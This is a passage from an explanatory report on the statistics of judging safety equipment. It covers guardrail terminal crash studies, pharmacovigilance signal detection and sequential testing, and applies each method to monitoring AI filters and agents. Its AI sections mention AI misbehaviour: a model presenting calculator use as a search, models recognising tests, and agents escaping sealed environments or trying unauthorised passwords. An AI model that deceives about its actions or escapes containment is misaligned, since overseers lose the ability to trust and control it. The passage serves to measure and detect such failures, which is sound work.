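Fisher's exact test makes this calculation by counting the possible deals. The more familiar chi-squared test uses an approximation that becomes unreliable when a cell of the table has an expected count below five, and here one is 0.7.

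Chitturi and colleagues ran Fisher's test on all five levels of injury together. The test adds up the probabilities of every possible split of the crash outcomes among the terminals that is at least as improbable as the observed one. The result was p = 0.02. If the terminals were equally safe and their crashes otherwise alike, a split at least that improbable would occur about 2% of the time. This does not mean there is a 2% chance that the terminals are equally safe. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05.

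The researchers then put deaths, incapacitating injuries and lesser visible injuries into one group and everything else into another. This time the difference was far from significant (p = 0.45). They published only those two comparisons for the full set of crashes, but two more can be made from the same counts.

| What counts as a bad outcome | ET-Plus | SKT | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death only | 4 of 44 (9.1%) | 3 of 407 (0.7%) | 0.002 |
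| All five levels kept separate | – | – | 0.02 |
| Death or incapacitating injury | 7 of 44 (15.9%) | 39 of 407 (9.6%) | 0.19 |
| Death or any visible injury | 12 of 44 (27.3%) | 91 of 407 (22.4%) | 0.45 |

Anyone who wanted to condemn or clear the ET-Plus could find a row that supported their view, so researchers should choose the grouping before they see the data.

### What each grouping assumes

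Keeping the five levels separate gives the few deaths a lot of influence, and deaths depend partly on luck. If the victims in two of the four fatal ET-Plus crashes had survived, the p-value for deaths alone would rise from 0.002 to 0.08. The test also does not account for the fact that death is worse than a bruise, so a low p-value shows that the two patterns of injury differ, but not which terminal is better.

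Grouping the top three levels counts a death the same as a bruise. That is reasonable if a bad terminal makes all injuries more common. But if it instead turns survivable crashes into fatal ones, as a rail through a car door might, the grouping hides the fault.

Chitturi and colleagues grouped deaths with injuries for two reasons. They wanted to avoid overemphasizing a few deaths, and police tend to grade lesser injuries as incapacitating, as Wisconsin's hospital records also showed. That tendency is a good reason to distrust the line between incapacitating and lesser injuries, but it gives little reason to combine either group with deaths, because police seldom misclassify deaths.

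The team also repeated both tests on four smaller sets of crashes, excluding those in which the car had rolled over or hit something else and, finally, those in which it had hit the terminal sideways. Across these sets, p stayed between 0.003 and 0.03 with the levels separate and between 0.33 and 0.82 with the levels grouped. The same deaths recur from one set to the next, so the results are not independent confirmations. In the smallest set, the ET-Plus had two fatal crashes in 16 and the SKT none in 201.

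Excluding crashes can also remove evidence of failure. The researchers acknowledged that a terminal may cause a car to roll over, and when it does, the rollover is part of how the terminal performed.

The researchers called their results "suggestive only" because the ET-Plus sample was so small and they didn't know the cars' speed, the angle of impact, or whether contractors had installed the terminals properly. Critics said the ET-Plus let the rail into the car, but police reports described this in only three of the 955 crashes, none of which involved an ET-Plus. Officers may have left it out of some reports, but nothing in the Wisconsin data links the four deaths to the alleged defect.

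The comparison also provides little evidence about Trinity's 2005 redesign. The SKT is another company's product, and the study did not separate ET-Plus terminals with the new four-inch channels from those with the old five-inch ones.

### The Alabama study

In October 2014, Kevin Schrum of the University of Alabama at Birmingham compared the ET-Plus with the ET-2000, Trinity's older model, using almost a decade of crashes in Missouri and Ohio. The ET-Plus was 1.36 times as likely to produce a severe injury and 2.86 times as likely to produce a death, according to WMAR's *Popular guardrail lining roadways more dangerous than earlier model, study says*. The Safety Institute, whose president was a prominent critic of the ET-Plus, and Missouri's highway commission each paid for part of the study.

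Schrum used a case-control design, which compares bad outcomes (the cases) with a sample of the equipment in general use (the controls). The researcher therefore doesn't have to find every minor crash. *Methods of Measuring Performance*, a chapter of the National Academies committee's report on terminals, gives the Missouri figures. The cases were terminals that cars had hit in single-vehicle crashes with a death or an incapacitating injury. The controls were all the terminals on the ten miles of road before each crash site.

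| | Terminals in severe crashes | Terminals on the preceding ten miles |
|---|---|---|
| ET-Plus | 93 | 1,200 |
| ET-2000 | 49 | 961 |

There were 1.90 ET-Plus terminals for every ET-2000 in the severe crashes, but 1.25 on the road nearby. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.52, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.06 to 2.17. The interval excludes 1, so the difference is statistically significant.

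But the result depends on drivers being equally likely to hit either model. If they hit each ET-Plus 1.52 times as often as each ET-2000, the difference would disappear. That could easily happen if road crews replace every wrecked ET-2000 with an ET-Plus, because the newer model would then accumulate at the bends and exits where cars keep leaving the road.

In an earlier study in Washington State, drivers hit one type of terminal four times as often as another over one year, for the same amount of passing traffic. Ramps had 3% of the terminals but 16 of the 30 crashes.

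FHWA asked four outside experts to review Schrum's study. FHWA (2015) reported that all four doubted the study's assumptions, worried about bias in the choice of crashes, questioned the decision to count only fatal and severe ones, and thought the findings were questionable or invalid. The agency had an interest in that verdict because it had kept the ET-Plus eligible for federal money. But the objections are sound. A study that counts only severe crashes cannot show whether a terminal is involved in many of them because it is more dangerous or because vehicles hit it more often.

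The Wisconsin study includes minor crashes, so it does not have this weakness, and it also found more deaths with the ET-Plus than its share of crashes would predict. Two studies with different flaws that reach the same result are better evidence than either alone, but still not strong evidence, because the ET-Plus may have been on more dangerous roads in both states.

### Johnson and Gabler's two answers

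Nicholas Johnson and Clay Gabler, the engineer who later checked the ET-Plus crash tests for FHWA, asked more broadly whether terminals that passed Report 350 were safer than older ones that did not.

Their 2014 study, which *Methods of Measuring Performance* also describes, used a federal sample of crashes severe enough that a vehicle had to be towed. It covered 711 vehicles that hit a guardrail or its end head-on between 1997 and 2008. The odds of a serious injury were 4.2 to 5.3 times as high with the older terminals.

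A 2015 study by the same researchers examined ordinary police-reported crashes in Michigan from 2011 and 2012. They identified the terminals from street-level photographs taken before the crash, which left 451 of 1,001 crashes usable. This time they found no significant difference between the older and newer terminals. The odds of injury were 3.6 times as high for drivers of cars as for drivers of pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles. Rollovers and unworn seat belts mattered far more than the type of terminal.

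The two results are compatible. The Michigan study counted moderate injuries as well as serious ones, and only 3.8% of its crashes, about 17, left the driver seriously hurt or dead. That is too few for a comparison that also adjusts for seat belts, rollovers and type of vehicle. Including moderate injuries gave Johnson and Gabler more cases, but if the newer terminals mainly prevent the worst injuries, it also made their effect harder to detect.

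The strength of both studies is their use of regression, a statistical method that estimates the terminal's effect while holding other recorded factors constant. Regression can't adjust for factors missing from the records. The 2014 study apparently did not adjust for road type.

### Washington's overlapping intervals

*Pilot In-Service Performance Evaluation of Guardrail Terminals in Washington State* (Abbott, Manchas and colleagues, 2022) compared the terminals on Washington's state highways using crashes from 2016 to 2020. Its summary reports "no measurable differences" between the major types. The figures below are for deaths and serious injuries in crashes involving the vehicles that terminals are designed to handle.

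| Terminal | Crashes with a death or serious injury | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slotted rail terminal | 5.0% | 2.9–8.5% |
| ET-Plus | 3.2% | 1.1–9.1% |
| Breakaway cable terminal | 2.8% | 1.0–7.9% |
| SKT | 2.7% | 1.2–6.3% |
| MSKT | 1.5% | 0.3–8.1% |
| SoftStop | 0% | 0–29.9% |

The study followed the new national guidelines, under which two terminals perform equivalently if their confidence intervals overlap. This rule makes a terminal more likely to pass when there is less data on it. The SoftStop had so few crashes that its true rate could be anywhere from zero to 30%, so it counts as equivalent to everything else in the table. With data from more crashes, its interval would shrink and it could fail the comparison.

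Whether the intervals overlap is also a poor test when there is plenty of data. If one terminal had 40 severe crashes in 400 and another had 64 in 400, the intervals would be about 7–13% and 13–20%. These just overlap, but a direct test of the difference would give p = 0.01.

The study could detect differences in common outcomes. The car went on to roll over or hit something else in 46% of crashes into the old breakaway cable terminal and 26% of crashes into the ET-Plus, and the intervals for the two rates did not overlap. About a hundred crashes per terminal were enough to distinguish these rates, but far too few to distinguish 3% from 5%. If the SKT's true rate of severe crashes was 2.7%, the ET-Plus's rate would have had to be about 11%, four times as high, for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

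The records also did not include whether the rail entered the car, so the researchers could not look for the failure that had made the ET-Plus notorious. The records lacked the angle of the hit too, and the researchers had to use the posted speed limit as a stand-in for the car's speed.

Comparing terminals across states can also mislead. Severe injuries occurred in 9.6% of SKT crashes in Wisconsin and 2.7% in Washington. The SKT is unlikely to be more than three times as dangerous in Wisconsin. Police in the two states probably graded injuries differently, or the states' records covered different kinds of crashes. Comparing Wisconsin's SKTs with Washington's ET-Plus terminals would have made the ET-Plus look much safer.

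### How many crashes a comparison needs

FHWA's report on its pilot study gives a formula for the number of crashes, *n*, needed to estimate how often a terminal's crashes cause death or serious injury:

*n* = *p*(1 − *p*)*z*²/*w*²

Here *p* is the expected rate, not a p-value, *w* is the margin of error the engineer will accept, and *z* depends on how confident the engineer wants to be. The standard error of a rate, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), measures how much the rate varies by chance from one sample to another. Setting *z* standard errors equal to *w* and solving for *n* gives the formula.

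In FHWA's example, the expected rate is 5%, the margin is three percentage points, and *z* is 1.44, which corresponds to 85% confidence. This gives *n* = 0.05 × 0.95 × 1.44² / 0.03², which rounds up to 110 crashes. At the more usual 95% confidence, *z* is 1.96 and *n* is 203, and at either confidence level, halving the margin quadruples the number of crashes needed.

With 110 crashes, the engineer learns that the true rate is probably between 2% and 8%. But according to the same report, typical Report 350 terminals have rates between 2% and 5%, so 110 crashes are too few to distinguish the best of them from the worst.

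Comparing two terminals takes many more crashes. The study needs a low risk of a false alarm, conventionally 5%, and a good chance of detecting a real difference, conventionally 80%. This second figure is called the study's power. For true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of crashes needed for each terminal is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For rates of 2% and 5%, this gives about 585 crashes per terminal, and a slightly more exact version gives 588, so an engineer should plan for about 590, or 1,180 in all. The Wisconsin team identified 44 ET-Plus crashes in nine years and would need about 120 years to reach 590 at that pace. Washington, with about 93 in five years, would need 32. Eight states that each collected crashes as fast as Washington could together reach 590 in four years, which is the best argument for joint studies.

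With smaller samples, "no significant difference" means only that the study did not find one. In an early trial of the ET-2000, for example, Wisconsin installed 43 of the terminals on an urban Interstate and recorded 20 crashes in five years, two with injuries and none fatal. The evaluators concluded that the terminals had performed well. But *Methods of Measuring Performance* points out that a failure that occurs in one crash out of 30 had a 51% chance of not appearing in those 20 crashes.

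An agency that wants evidence of safety has to decide how much worse than the old terminal the new one may be, then test whether the data rule out a larger difference. Suppose both terminals have a true severe-injury rate of 3%, and the agency will tolerate an increase of two percentage points. It would need about 900 crashes per terminal for an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase, at the usual 5% risk of error. Under this approach, a small study counts against the new terminal instead of in its favor, which gives the manufacturer a reason to want good data.

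Researchers can learn more from small samples by using Bayesian methods, which combine data on new crashes with older data or expert opinion. But when there are few new crashes, the result depends heavily on the older data or opinion the researchers chose.

### Roads and contractors

A larger sample does not help if the two terminals are on different kinds of road. In one Connecticut district in the 1990s, 1% of barrier crashes on Interstates caused death or incapacitating injury, compared with 5% on other roads. If two hypothetical terminals, A and B, had 1,000 crashes each, with most of A's on Interstates and most of B's on other roads, A could have fewer serious injuries even if it worked no better than B.

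| | Interstate crashes | Other crashes | Severe crashes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 200 | 800 | 4.2% |
| A, if it is exactly as safe as B | 800 | 200 | 1.8% |
| A, if it doubles the risk on every road | 800 | 200 | 3.6% |

Terminal B looks more than twice as dangerous as terminal A if the two are equally safe, and it still looks more dangerous if A is actually twice as dangerous. Statisticians call this confounding. Data from a million crashes would give the same wrong answer with a very narrow confidence interval, because the interval accounts only for chance.

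Installation can also bias the comparison in either direction. When Wisconsin tried out the ET-2000, a manufacturer's representative watched the crews install it. Terminals installed with such care may perform better than the same model put up by an ordinary contractor. But a new model may look worse than it is if crews have not yet learned to install it.

The usual remedy is to compare crashes that happened in similar conditions, for example Interstate crashes only with each other. This would give the right answer for A and B, but it splits a small sample into smaller ones. The ET-Plus group had four deaths, so the Wisconsin researchers could hardly have divided them by road type, speed limit and quality of installation.

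A better remedy would be for a state to choose between the two models at random for each new site. The models would then end up on similar roads with similar drivers, including in ways that nobody had thought to record. None of these research teams had data from random assignment, because engineers and contractors had chosen the terminals.

### Two versions of an AI filter

AI developers face the same problem when they compare two versions of a safeguard that serve different users. Suppose a developer keeps an old filter on its consumer chatbot and puts a new one on its business product. One consumer request in 1,000 is harmful, but only one business request in 10,000 is. The old filter misses 2% of harmful requests and the new one misses 4%.

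| | Old filter, consumers | New filter, businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 million | 1 million |
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful requests missed | 20 | 4 |

The new filter misses twice as large a share of harmful requests as the old one, but the developer's dashboard, which divides failures by all requests, would show a failure rate one-fifth as high. Dividing by harmful requests instead corrects the comparison in this example. The correction would be incomplete if the consumers included more skilled attackers, whose requests are harder to catch.

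Developers can randomize far more easily than highway departments. They can assign each account to one version by chance and compare the results. They should assign and count whole accounts rather than requests, because requests from one person are not independent. If one determined attacker gets through 50 times, that is closer to one failure than to 50. Attackers may also open several accounts and use the one with the weaker filter, a problem that a randomized trial of roadside hardware would not have.

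Replaying old requests through both versions is even more efficient. Suppose a developer replays 1,000 harmful requests, and the old filter misses 20 while the new one misses 30. If these were separate samples of requests, the difference would not be significant (p = 0.15). But because both filters received the same requests, the developer can compare their misses one by one. Suppose both missed the same 18, the old filter alone missed another 2, and the new filter alone missed another 12. If the filters were equally good, each of those 14 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur only 1.3% of the time. However, a replay doesn't capture how a real attacker would have changed tactics after the new filter's first refusal.

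Sample size is less of an obstacle for common failures. OpenAI forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns for one of its models. To detect a doubling of that rate with 80% power, a developer would need about 274,000 turns from each version, if the turns were independent. That is a small sample for a service with hundreds of millions of users. The main obstacle is then the accuracy of the grader that checks those turns. If it wrongly flags one harmless turn in 10,000, it adds about 27 false failures to each version's count, and a true doubling looks like an increase of less than 50%.

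When failures are rare, the ability to detect a difference between two failure rates depends much more on the number of failures than on the number of uses. Detecting that one version of a safeguard fails twice as often as another takes about 24 failures of the better version and 47 of the worse one, whether they come from a thousand uses or a billion. Comparing two limits on an AI agent this way could mean waiting for about 71 break-ins, which is too many to accept.

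Developers can instead compare a more common event that tends to come before the serious one, such as an agent trying a password that nobody gave it. Washington's terminal data show how this could work. According to Abbott and colleagues, death or serious injury was 8.7 times as likely when a car rolled over or hit something else after the terminal as when it did not, and these rollovers and second impacts were about ten times as common as severe crashes. Developers would first have to show that password attempts predict break-ins, which requires at least a few break-ins or a realistic simulation of them.

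## Finding an early signal in reports and logs

At the pace of the Wisconsin study, researchers would need about 120 years to collect enough ET-Plus crashes for a sound comparison. Somebody has to decide much sooner, on weaker evidence, whether the terminal needs investigating.

Drug regulators make such decisions every month. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, and the regulators search these reports for signals, which are patterns that deserve a closer look.

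### What counts as a signal

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines a signal as information that suggests a new causal link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and is plausible enough to justify checking. The information can come from a single source.

The agency's staff and national authorities first check whether the reports contain enough evidence of a possible link and whether the link is already known. A reviewer then has 30 days to decide whether an EU committee should examine the signal. If so, the signal is called "confirmed," which is misleading because nobody has yet established that the medicine caused anything. The committee then assesses all the available evidence. If it cannot establish a causal link, the signal counts as refuted, but only "at that point in time," since later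 evidence may revive it.

Reviewers give a report of a suspected drug reaction more weight if the timing fits, if there is no other likely cause, and if the reaction ended when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when the patient took it again. Nobody can repeat a car crash this way, but an AI developer can come close by replaying a request through the old and new versions of a filter.

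### A ratio that needs no denominator

Regulators seldom know exactly how many people have taken a drug. *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* points out that estimates of exposure come mostly from sales figures, and that many side effects go unreported. Highway agencies often know even less about how many cars have hit each type of terminal.

The proportional reporting ratio avoids the problem by comparing reports with other reports. Suppose a national office collects reports of problems with guardrail terminals, and some describe a rail entering the car.

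| | Rail entered the car | Other problems | All reports | Share with rail in car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device A | 12 | 48 | 60 | 20% |
| All other devices | 30 | 570 | 600 | 5% |

The ratio is (12/60) ÷ (30/600), or 4. If device A had the same mix of problems as the other devices, about three of its 60 reports would describe a rail in the car.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) sets three minimum criteria for a signal: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chance alone would produce a chi-squared statistic that high less than 5% of the time. Device A meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared statistic of about 18. Many analysts now check instead that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is entirely above 1. For device A, it runs from 2.2 to 7.4.

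Evans and colleagues tried their criteria on the 15 new drugs with the most reports in Britain and found 481 signals from 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably symptoms of the disease being treated, and 17%, or about 80, needed further evaluation. The method can therefore find real side effects, but most of those it found were already known.

With a lower threshold, reviewers find problems sooner but have more false leads to check. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) advises that analysts with too many false leads increase the minimum number of reports rather than the minimum ratio, because a real side effect may raise the risk only slightly.

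The ratio depends on the mix of problems reported for each device, so a ratio of 4 does not mean that device A is four times as likely to spear a car. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) warns against using such ratios to estimate risk or to compare two drugs. If device A caused every kind of problem twice as often as its rivals, it would have twice as many reports, but its ratio would be 1 because the mix would be the same. If it let the rail into the car as often as its rivals but caused only half as many other problems, its ratio would be about 1.9, even though it would be the safer device.

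The ratio could be useful for AI models that anyone can download, because nobody knows how much people use them. An incident database could compare the share of malware cases among reports about one such model with the share among reports about all the others. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can count uses directly, so it needs the ratio less.

### Publicity and selective reporting

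Suppose nine of device A's 12 reports of a rail in the car came from a law firm that had advertised for such cases. Without those nine, device A would have three such reports out of 51, and its ratio would fall from 4 to 1.2. All nine crashes may be real, but the comparison is unfair because nobody advertised for victims of the other devices.

Publicity distorts the ratio less if it makes people report every kind of problem more often. If all of device A's reports doubled, it would have 24 out of 120, and the ratio would still be 4. Publicity about one particular failure raises the ratio.

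*The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* (MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie, 2020) measured both effects in New Zealand, where a government agency had switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Before any news coverage, the national database received six reports a month about the new version. In the last four months of 2018, when television news ran four critical stories, it received 79 a month. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month, or from about one for every 15 reports to one for every three.

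MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect experience it or blame the drug for an ordinary symptom. Some patients may also have had the symptoms earlier and learned from television where to report them. Reports of dizziness rose too, from 0.2 to 7 a month, although the stories did not mention it.

In an earlier New Zealand case, reports rose even more sharply after the manufacturer of a thyroid drug changed the color, taste and inactive ingredients of its tablets but kept the same active ingredient. According to *The Nocebo Effect*, reports went from 14 in 30 years to more than 1,400 in 18 months.

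Still, regulators cannot dismiss every burst of reports as the result of publicity. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, the same brand's formula changed in Israel in 2011, and patients reported hormonal problems while their doctors were still unaware of the change. The health ministry heard about only some of these cases. It also did not know that similar changes in Denmark and New Zealand had led to hundreds of reports, because the manufacturer had not properly informed it.

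Publicity about one product can also hide a problem with another. In France, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects of a reformulated thyroid drug in 2017, 42% of the year's total for all drugs, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. Suppose the terminal office likewise receives another 200 reports about a notorious device B, and 100 of them describe a rail in the car. The share for device A's rivals rises from 5% to 16%, and device A's ratio falls from 4 to 1.2, although nothing about device A has changed.

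Analysts can check for this by repeating the calculation without the notorious product, as Cutroneo and colleagues recommend. They can also plot the ratio over time to see whether it rose before or after the news broke.

### Testing while the data arrive

Reports and logs keep arriving, so analysts look at them repeatedly. An ordinary significance test is designed for a single look at a sample whose size was chosen in advance. At the usual 5% level, one look has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Repeating the test as data accumulate raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14% after five looks, 25% after 20, and nearly a third after a year of weekly looks. An analyst who never stopped testing would eventually get a false alarm even if the safeguard worked.

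Testing for many problems at once also makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests for 20 unrelated kinds of misbehavior, each at the 5% significance level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 studies of drug reports, which found that most of the studies had not dealt adequately with this problem.

Sequential tests are designed for checking data repeatedly as they come in. The classic version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, keeps a running score of how well the data fit one failure rate compared with another.

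Suppose reviewers audit messages that a filter should have blocked. The developer accepts a miss rate of 1% but fears that the rate has risen to 2%. A miss is twice as likely at 2% as at 1%, so each miss adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to the score. A catch is slightly less likely at 2% (a 98% chance rather than 99%), so each catch subtracts ln(0.99/0.98), or about 0.010.

The developer also has to choose what risk of error to accept, here a 5% risk of a false alarm if the true miss rate is 1% and a 10% risk of clearing the filter if the true miss rate is 2%. The alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89, where the results are 18 times as likely under a 2% miss rate as under a 1% rate. The developer clears the filter if the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95), or −2.25.

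| Misses so far | Alarm if they all occur within | Filter cleared if there are no more by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 222 messages |
| 5 | 61 messages | 569 messages |
| 10 | 408 messages | 915 messages |
| 15 | 754 messages | 1,261 messages |

At a true rate of 2%, each message raises the score by an average of 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.01015, or about 0.0039. The score ends at 2.89 about 90% of the time and at −2.25 about 10% of the time, for an average of 2.38. Dividing 2.38 by 0.0039 gives an average of about 600 audited messages per decision. The real figure is a little higher because the last miss usually pushes the score past 2.89. A single test with the same error limits would need about 1,200 messages.

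Once the developer has cleared the filter, it should reset the score to zero and start a new round. If it let the score keep falling, a year of good results would delay the alarm when a new problem appeared. But each round has a 5% risk of a false alarm, so a filter that misses only 1% would trigger one about every 13,000 audited messages. The developer could cut the risk to 0.1% per round, but it would then need about 1,500 messages on average, instead of 600, to reach a decision when the true miss rate was 2%.

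The calculation also assumes that messages are independent, but several messages from the same attacker are not. *RAW* (2026), which presents a method for studying refusals in real chat logs, recommends accounting for repeat users in the margin of error because they are common. For the filter audit, the developer could include only one message from each account.

A bigger difficulty is finding 600 messages that the filter should have blocked. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 6 million messages to include 600 harmful ones.

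### Misses that leave no trace

The filter's own log is little help in finding misses because it does not mark them. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022), a report for Britain's transport department, describes the same problem with driverless shuttles. A shuttle that saves data only when it detects a collision will save nothing about one it misses.

Perren and colleagues suggest inspecting the shuttles every day for unexplained damage and using reports from the police and the public. An inspection might find a dented panel that nobody reported, but a shuttle that ran over a pedestrian's foot might show no damage, so someone would have to report it. A public hotline would also bring in many irrelevant complaints.

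AI developers have four main ways to look for misses.

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit | People read a random sample of the messages that the filter passed | Rare failures, and harm spread over several conversations |
| Planted test cases | Staff send known harmful requests through the live system | Attacks that the staff have not thought of |
| Independent detector | A separately built model rechecks what the filter passed | Anything that both models overlook |
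| User reports | Users flag bad answers | Harmful answers that the user wanted or did not recognize as harmful |

Planted cases solve the problem of having too few cases, since staff can send 600 harmful requests in minutes. Staff can also use them to check whether human reviewers are paying attention, provided the reviewers don't know which cases are planted. But planted cases only measure how well the filter stops known attacks, and it may miss new ones much more often.

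An independent detector makes audits more efficient by helping reviewers find suspicious cases. Suppose a filter passes 10 million messages in a week and the detector marks 10,000 of them as suspicious. Reviewers read 1,000 of the marked messages and find 20 harmful ones, which suggests about 200 among all 10,000. They also read 10,000 unmarked messages and find no harmful ones. By the 3/*n* rule for a sample without failures, up to 0.03% of the unmarked messages, or about 3,000, could still be harmful. The unmarked messages could therefore contain 15 times as many harmful ones as the marked messages.

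The overlap between two methods gives another estimate of the total number of misses. Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way. Suppose the detector finds 40 misses and users report 30, with 12 on both lists. Users reported 30% of the misses the detector found. If they also reported 30% of all misses, there were 100 in total, including 42 that neither method found. This estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same obvious cases, which seems likely here.

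All of these methods except planted cases require someone to label each message as harmful or not. In their study of AI monitoring for NIST, Rao and colleagues quote a paper that calls such labels "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable."

### Measurements on live traffic

OpenAI has published unusually detailed measurements of this kind. Williams and colleagues had new models answer messages from earlier conversations, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the results from real use, then applied the same automatic graders to the real traffic. The test was not a pure forecast, because they had updated their method after the model's release.

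OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the method's estimates had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so it might estimate a true rate of 10 per 100,000 as 15 or about 7. The method was also good at predicting whether a problem would get better or worse. For disallowed content, such as sexual material, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time when the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts, which OpenAI was using for launch decisions, were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

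A large gap between the forecast rate of a misbehavior and its real rate can serve as a signal to the developer. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search, was far more common in GPT-5.4 than forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of the gap to differences between their simulation and the real service, so although the misbehavior was real, the gap mainly reflected an error in the forecast.

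The simulation also avoided the problem of models recognizing tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones, while it classified nearly all of the traditional tests as tests. A developer that wants realistic planted cases could therefore build them from real conversations.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and websites that keep changing. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 records of OpenAI's staff using coding agents, and had another model imitate the agents' tools so that the new model could not damage anything real. They then gave a model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. With a basic imitation of the tools, it wrongly picked the simulated record 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original code and examples of past tool responses, among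 other aids, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the records were indistinguishable.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. With the public conversations, the method still identified the better of two models 64% of the time.

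OpenAI says the method cannot measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of deception, so they could miss deception that does not appear in that reasoning.

Published figures for filters are often less informative. *SIRF* (2026) describes a commercial system that has spent several months rechecking cases flagged by a simpler model. On flagged traffic from hundreds of thousands of users, it automatically escalated about 10% of cases and released about 20% of the simpler model's false positives. The paper withholds absolute volumes, exact thresholds and confidence intervals, and presents the figures as evidence that the system works in production, not as a measure of how well it works. SIRF rechecks only flagged cases, so the figures cannot show how much harmful material the simpler model missed.

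Live traffic can also change while researchers are measuring it. The refusal rate in the chat logs that *RAW* analyzed tripled during the collection period. This barely affected the paper's main estimates, but a developer comparing the latest month with the average for the whole period could mistake a long-running trend for a sudden fault.

### When one event is enough

Some events should start an inquiry the first time they happen. The European Medicines Agency recommends keeping a list of "designated medical events," which reviewers examine regardless of the statistics. Medicines cause most cases of these events, so even one report deserves attention. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of torsade de pointes, a rare and dangerous heart rhythm disturbance.

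Death alone is a less useful reason to prioritize a report. The agency warns that doing so for every death may produce many false signals, because an event's severity is not a good guide to whether the medicine caused it.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards. A guardrail that enters a car after the car hits its terminal head-on at 50 mph is a good trigger, because the terminal is meant to prevent that. A death at a terminal is a weaker trigger, because the driver may have been unbelted or going 90 mph. For AI, an agent that reaches the internet from a supposedly sealed test environment is a good trigger, because one escape proves that the environment was not sealed.

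A severe event can still justify a quick check. Perren and colleagues want manufacturers of driverless shuttles to immediately report to the regulator any collision that causes injury and any event that invalidates the safety case.

A single event can also be strong statistical evidence. Suppose a developer's safety case says that agents escape no more than once in 10 million sessions, and one escapes in the first 100,000. If the claim were true, the chance of an escape that early would be at most 1%. This reasoning works only if the developer made the claim before the escape, because almost any accident looks very improbable once investigators know all its details.

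When a single case is enough to trigger an investigation, investigators may spend their limited time on the case with the best photographs or the most persistent lawyer rather than the one that poses the most risk. The ET-Plus got two task forces and eight new crash tests, while competing terminals that had failed in similar ways got far less scrutiny. Claude's false murder tip made national news even though it had ended up in a spam folder. Small harms spread over many users may get no attention.

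This is a good argument against triggers based on news coverage and against treating every death as a signal. It is weaker against a list, written in advance, of events that are very unlikely unless the safeguard has failed, because such a list applies equally to an escape that no journalist hears about. Investigators can also start by searching for similar cases, so that they soon have a count as well as a story. A developer can set aside a fixed number of hours each month for random audits, so that vivid cases don't take up all the reviewers' time.

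## How approvals of roadside hardware were reopened

In 2016, at least six people in the United States died after part of an X-Lite guardrail terminal entered their car. The X-Lite had passed its crash tests and had an eligibility letter from FHWA. The agency reviewed the terminal in 2017 and left the letter in force, while one state after another stopped buying X-Lites and some removed those already installed. Neither FHWA nor the states had data that could show whether the X-Lite was more dangerous than competing terminals.

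### The X-Lite crashes

When a car hits the head of an X-Lite squarely, three 12.5-foot lengths of rail slide along one another like sections of a telescope, and friction slows the car. The bolts joining the lengths must shear before the next length can move. A New Zealand company designed the original version. A subsidiary of Lindsay Corporation, which mainly makes irrigation equipment, developed and sold the X-Lite, and FHWA issued its letter for the device in 2011.

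The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Special Crash Investigations On-Site Guardrail End Treatment Impact Investigation* (2018) describes the earliest of the crashes below. On a rainy night in May 2016, a Chevrolet spun off a Missouri exit ramp and hit an X-Lite guardrail terminal with its passenger door. The first length of rail slid almost to the end of the second, but the bolts at the next joint did not shear. The head of the terminal ended up 33 inches inside the car. The driver, who was not wearing a seat belt, died at the scene.

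Most details of the later crashes come from court papers and from *Lindsay X-LITE Guardrail End Terminal Litigation*, an account by Cohen Milstein, a law firm that sued Lindsay over four of the crashes.

| Date | Place | Where the terminal came in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | Exit ramp, Missouri | Passenger door | Driver killed |
| June 29, 2016 | Interstate 40, Tennessee | Front fender and floor | Two people killed |
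| July 2, 2016 | Interstate 75, Tennessee | Dashboard | Passenger killed |
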